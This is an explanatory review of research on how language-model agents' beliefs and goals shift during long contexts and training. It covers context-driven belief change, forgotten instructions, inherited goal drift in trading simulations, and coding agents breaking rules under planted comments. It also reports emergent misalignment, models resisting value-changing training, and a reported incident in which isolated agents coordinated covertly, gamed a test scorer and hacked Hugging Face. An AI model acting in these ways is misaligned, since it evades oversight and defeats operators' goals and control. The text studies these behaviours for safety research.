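Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, compared models' answers before and after other activities. In the debates and persuasion, the questions were moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. In the reading and research, they were about politics. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, as booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. These are the percentages of positions that shifted:

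| Activity | GPT-5, statements | GPT-5, actions | Claude 4 Sonnet, statements | Claude 4 Sonnet, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with another model | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion by another model | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading long texts | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Researching on the web | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

The models' statements and actions often changed by different amounts. During persuasion, their statements changed within the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Someone who only asked GPT-5 for its opinion after it had done some research would have missed most of the change in its actions.

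A shift may be justified, since Bayes' rule requires an agent to respond to good evidence. The experiment does not establish how far the arguments should have moved the models. Many of the questions also concern values. A model that comes to support a ban on single-use plastics may have changed its estimate of the harm plastics do, or how much it cares about that harm. Similarly, some apparent goal drift in an agent may be a change of belief.

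### How much comes from the way researchers ask?

People also give inconsistent answers about probabilities, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026) argue in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that any single answer may be a noisy measurement of an underlying belief. This could explain some of the failures on the medical tasks. Suppose a model's underlying credence is 0.7, but it writes 0.6 when asked. A decision based on the 0.7 would contain information that the 0.6 lacks, even though the same belief produced both.

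Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then inferred one number $z$ between 0 and 1 for each case, and assumed that the chance of a yes to decision question $j$ rises with it:

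$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

For example, if $\alpha_j$ is 1.4 and $\beta_j$ is 1, the model is more likely than not to answer yes when $z$ is above about 0.2.

For the most capable models, a single number per case, inferred from some of a model's answers, predicted its other answers well. These numbers put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using two numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. A single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined for the best models, but much less for weak ones.

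The questions also presented the same decision in different forms. A model might read that it should act if the probability is above 33%, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet wins two points or loses one. An agent that maximises its expected score would make the same choice in all three. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was a bet. The strongest models showed little difference.

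Models may also be inconsistent between conversations partly because they reason differently in each one. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. It can therefore be more accurate to attribute a belief to the model in one conversation than to the model in general.

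Yamin and colleagues controlled for some of these effects in the medical tests. Rewording the request for a probability changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers about as much as repeating it did, but changed Llama's more. The failures remained after they corrected any consistent distortion in the stated probabilities, though this correction would not remove random noise. In their work on costs, averaging five answers changed the estimated cost ratios by less than 2%. Filbry and colleagues compared separate and shared conversations and found that the method of asking matters, but their comparison does not separate noise from differences in reasoning.

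### Separating beliefs from preferences

Estimating beliefs and preferences separately is best justified for capable models that make a single decision about a yes-or-no question. For each of hundreds of flights, an investigator could ask the booking agent in one conversation for the probability that the flight will leave, and in another whether it would choose the flight or the train. If the agent starts choosing the flight once its stated probability passes 0.75, the train has a utility of about 0.75. The investigator should then check that the switching point stays the same when the wording changes.

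The two estimates may still not hold when the prompt changes. Yamin and colleagues told models how costly each mistake was, and predicted how much the models' decisions would improve if the models' beliefs stayed the same. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. When they supplied accurate probabilities and assumed that the models' implied costs stayed the same, the correlation was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they re-estimated the costs from the new decisions, but those were the same decisions they were trying to explain.

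An agent's beliefs and preferences may both change over a long session. If the agent starts avoiding an airline, it may have come to expect more delays or to treat each delay as more costly. These changes can have the same effect on its choices, because a 20% chance of a delay that costs the traveller $50 has the same expected cost as a 10% chance of one that costs her $100. When the agent's stated probabilities no longer predict its choices, an investigator can report which fares it accepts in which settings, but cannot tell whether its beliefs or its preferences have changed.

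## What changes an AI agent's goals, and which part of the system has them?

Goal drift is movement of an agent's behaviour away from its assigned goal during a task. For example, a traveller may ask for the cheapest trip and the agent, after a long search, books a fast one. The model may no longer receive the text of the request, it may be repeating what it did on earlier bookings, or it may have adopted another aim, such as comfort, from something it read during the search.

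### Remembering an instruction without following it

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each conversation, a user set a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asked questions that invited longer answers. At a chosen point, the researchers split the conversation into two copies. In one, the user asked the next question, and in the other, the user asked the model to restate the rule. Because the copies were separate, the request to restate the rule could not remind the model to follow it when answering the question.

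The models answered the question and kept the rule in about 91% of 875 tests. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule it had broken. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accounted for more than half of the failures, the figure was still 84.4%. The success rate was 90.9% at the third turn and 90.0% at the twelfth, so length made little difference in conversations this short. The models used no tools, and answers that kept the rule but handled the question badly also counted as failures. Still, an investigator who asks an agent for its goal may be told the assigned goal while the agent's behaviour fits a different one.

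Agents can also lose an instruction completely. During a long task, an agent's software may replace the record of earlier steps with a summary, a process developers call compaction. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) warns that compaction can silently erase constraints. If the summary lists 40 fares but omits "no overnight trips", the model cannot follow the rule because the rule is no longer in its input.

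*Remember When It Matters* (2026) deals with requirements that stop influencing an agent's decisions during a long task. It adds a second model that keeps notes and decides when to remind the first. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 37.6% to 45.9%. Opus 4.6 gained only 2.4 percentage points from the same kind of help. The notes also covered failed attempts and facts about the environment, so better memory of the goal may explain only part of the gain.

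### Copying earlier behaviour

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied agents that manage a fund in a simulated stock market. The system prompt assigns a goal, such as maximising profit. The stocks that serve this goal conflict with a competing goal, low emissions. Each quarter the agent trades, and it receives emails and news stories that favour the competing goal without ordering the agent to adopt it. Drift at time $t$ is

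$$GD_t = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{S_t - M_t}{B_t}$$

where $S_t$ is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, $M_t$ is the money in stocks that do not, and $B_t$ is the total budget. An agent with 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3.

GPT-4o mini, the oldest model in the study, drifted under this pressure, while the newer models, from 2025, showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini partway through, showing them its record of bad trades. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The effect depended on the task. Most models recovered fully in a simpler simulation where the agent had to rank insured hospital patients ahead of uninsured ones.

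The market simulation comes from *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), which tested four older models. It measured drift by comparing each agent's purchases under pressure with its purchases when left alone. For example, an agent that spent 80% of its budget on the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure had a drift of 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Telling the agents to ignore everything else reduced drift significantly.

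In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to minimising emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters. The agents were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for this drift:

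- Distance from the instruction. They replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance alone does not explain it.
- Copying. They kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense. The more nonsense the record contained, the more the agents drifted, and the models that had drifted most before tended to do so again.
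- Reasoning about the goal. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini continue each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it did with its own record, and Claude drifted more.

Most of these correlations and differences were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence for copying only suggestive. The later takeover experiments support the copying explanation, because models that did not drift on their own drifted after reading another model's trades.

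Copying can also keep an agent pursuing a goal after it has been replaced. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the assigned goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They may just have been continuing a pattern, but someone who saw only the later quarters might conclude that they had a lasting preference for profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched to the new goal.

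### Taking up another aim

If an agent only copied its past behaviour, it should be about equally easy to push towards either of two competing values. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, using three models from 2025. Each agent received 12 programming requests and a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Comments in the code gave reasons to break the rule. The researchers then reversed the rule and the comments.

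GPT-5 mini, when told to favour speed, increasingly followed the comments about security, and by the ninth request it broke the rule in every run. It did not drift this way when told to favour security. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke its rules without the comments, but with them it drifted towards privacy in one experiment and security in another. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy when comments described raw user data as more useful. It stopped anonymising the data and told the user so.

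Saebo and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to values the models acquired in training. That is plausible, but some comments supposedly came from auditors or security reviewers. An agent that believed them might have concluded that its operator no longer wanted the rule, in which case it was still trying to serve the operator. Warnings about security may also be more believable than reasons to ignore it.

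An agent can also adopt a goal from another agent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, a research nonprofit, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that around 700 of them eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face. One agent issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Levine describes hundreds of agents as having adopted a goal that came from another AI agent rather than a human.

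It is less clear how far their goals changed. The agents were already trying to trick the test's automated scorer, and the attack grew out of that effort, so hacking Hugging Face may have been a new way to pursue the same goal. Other behaviour is harder to explain this way. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", stalled, and then apparently agreed to try an experiment that would make its own attempt fail. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused. However, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

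### Change through training

The network's parameters stayed the same in all these experiments, so a new conversation would start without the drift. Training changes the parameters, so it can affect every later conversation. The best-known example of narrow training with broad effects is the GPT-4o model that Betley and colleagues trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and that later suggested hiring an assassin. After the training, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming.

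In a control experiment, a model trained on the same code did not become broadly harmful when the user in the training examples had asked for the code for a security class. So the effect depended on both the code and what it implied about its author. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues explains this well. Training a model to secretly plant security flaws makes a malicious character more likely in other conversations, because someone who does that is probably malicious. Flawed code requested for a class probably comes from someone who is just being helpful.

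OpenAI researchers reported further support in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern inside the network that is associated with morally dubious characters in its training text. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers more harmful, and weakening it made them less harmful. This is evidence that training had changed which character the network tends to produce. It is weaker evidence that the model had acquired a new goal, because a model that gives harmful answers a fifth of the time may not be pursuing anything in particular.

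Greenblatt and colleagues found that language models sometimes tried to prevent training from changing their values, without being instructed to. Arike and colleagues cite this as a sign that models may have goals of their own. The theory of goal preservation predicts such resistance from an agent that foresees how a change would affect its behaviour, but occasional resistance does not show that models generally protect their values.

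### What has the goal?

A developer who wants to change a booking agent's goal could retrain the network, rewrite the prompt, clear the record, replace the software or cut the agent off from other agents. Which of these will work depends on which part of the system has the goal.

On one view, the goal belongs to the persona. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds compare a chatbot to an actor improvising a part. Each new line of text narrows the range of characters the network might be playing, and post-training has already made the Assistant the most likely one. On this view, a model that continues from a record of bad trades may drift from its goal because the record suggests that a bad trader is writing.

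In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), AI researcher Richard Ngo instead treats an agent as a coalition of parts that have their own goals and cooperate to make decisions. The committees of utility functions that represent preferential gaps are a similar but simpler idea. On this view, a coding agent might contain one part that favours following rules and another that favours security. Comments about security would then strengthen the second part until it outweighed the first.

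A third view is that the network itself has goals, which it pursues through whatever character it is playing. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) describes how training might produce a network that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own, which could differ from the one the developers used in training. Such a network might behave well only while it expected good behaviour to serve its objective.

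The goal could also belong to a single run, which is one copy of the network working on one task, or to the whole agent, which includes the model's tools and memory. A group may have a goal too. Chai and Railton note that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. They describe agency as a set of capacities that each come in degrees: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. The agents on the message board divided up work and shared what they learned, so as a group they had at least some of these capacities.

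These views make different predictions about what happens when the context changes:

| What has the goal | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network | The same aim guides every persona | Aims that vary with the persona and serve no common end |
| The persona | The aim changes when the text suggests another character | The same unprompted aim in very different characters |
| A coalition of parts | The context shifts the balance, and an overruled aim can return | An overruled aim that stays lost when the context favours it again |
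| The single run | Each copy puts its own task first | Copies that sacrifice their own results for others |
| The agent with its tools | New memory or software changes the aim | The same aim after such a change |
| The group | The aim survives the loss of any one member | Cooperation that stops when one member leaves |

More than one row can be right. The takeover experiments fit the persona view, though simple copying would also explain them. The asymmetry in the coding experiments suggests that something in the agent persists when the prompt changes. It could be a part of a coalition, a goal of the network or a stable trait of the Assistant. The fact that the agent accepted failure for the group is evidence against assigning the goal to the single run, but the agent could also have been playing the character of a loyal team member.

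### When is a goal more than a redescription?

A supporter of any of these views can defend it by describing the goal loosely enough. For example, if a network behaves differently in every conversation, someone can still say its one goal is to do whatever each conversation suggests.

Any behaviour maximises some utility function. An agent's bookings last month, for example, maximise a function that assigns 1 to that exact sequence of bookings and 0 to every other sequence. But this function doesn't predict what the agent will book next month. Attributing a goal to an agent is informative only if it predicts the agent's behaviour better than rival explanations do.

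The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended such attributions on this basis. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett's example of a useless case is a lectern. Saying that it "wants" to stay where it is adds nothing, because physics already predicts that it will not move. But someone who assumes that a chess program wants to win can predict many of its moves without knowing its code. Arike and colleagues adopt this stance for their trading agents and make no claims about what happens inside them. Levine considers the stance increasingly useful for AI agents, and observes that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

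Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Their measure asks how much better a utility function predicts an agent's choices than random choice does. For a choice among $n$ options, it is

$$G_U = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p_\beta(a) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $a$ is the option the agent takes and $p_\beta(a)$ is the probability that logit choice gives it under utility function $U$. The investigator picks the $\beta$ that fits best.

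Suppose a booking agent repeatedly chooses between two trips and takes the cheaper one 90% of the time. With a utility of 1 for the cheaper trip and 0 for the other, the best $\beta$ is about 2.2, which predicts the cheaper trip with probability 0.9. The score is

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53$$

An agent that always took the cheaper trip would score 1, and one that chose at random would score 0.

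A high score does not show that the agent cares about fares. Suppose the site usually lists the cheaper trip first, so the agent also takes the first trip 97% of the time. A utility function that rewards taking the first trip scores 0.81. To separate the two explanations, the investigator can shuffle the list. If the agent still takes the first trip 97% of the time but now takes the cheaper one only half the time, the score for low fares falls to 0. Arike and colleagues ran a similar test when they replaced the agents' earlier trades with nonsense, since copying and forgetting would produce different results.

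### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, measures of it only show how well a formal model fits a system, and the result depends on how the investigator describes goals and agents.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern goals the agent cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate their measure with a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. Rajcic and Søgaard remove the cheese, which makes every path equally good. A mouse that badly wants cheese then looks the same as one that wanders at random, and both score 0. A defender of the measure can answer that 0 is the right score, because that maze gives no evidence either way, and that the investigator should test the mouse in another one. Rajcic and Søgaard accept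 that such technical problems can be fixed. They cite a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first measures what an agent can do and then how fully it uses that ability for a given goal.

Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An agent that books cheap trips may want low fares, fares below $100, or praise from the traveller. An investigator can separate any two of these with a new test, such as offering only trips above $100. But the list of possible goals is endless, and no finite set of tests will separate them all. Looking inside the network does not avoid the problem. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to recognise goal-directed networks from their internal activity, but they first had to decide which networks to count as examples.

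These arguments show that the claim "this agent is goal-directed" is incomplete until someone specifies the utility function, the options and the range of situations. Any other investigator can then calculate the same score from the same choices. What to specify still depends on what the investigator wants to know.

Rajcic and Søgaard also note that the measure treats the agent as acting alone. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that goal-directedness may emerge among interacting agents, and suggest studying it in simulations. Simpler comparisons are still possible without the full calculation. For the agents on the message board, an investigator could compare three predictions: that each agent maximises its own test score, that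 it advances the group's project, or that it carries out the latest assignment it has read. These predictions would differ if an agent received an assignment that would spoil its own attempt and do nothing for the group.
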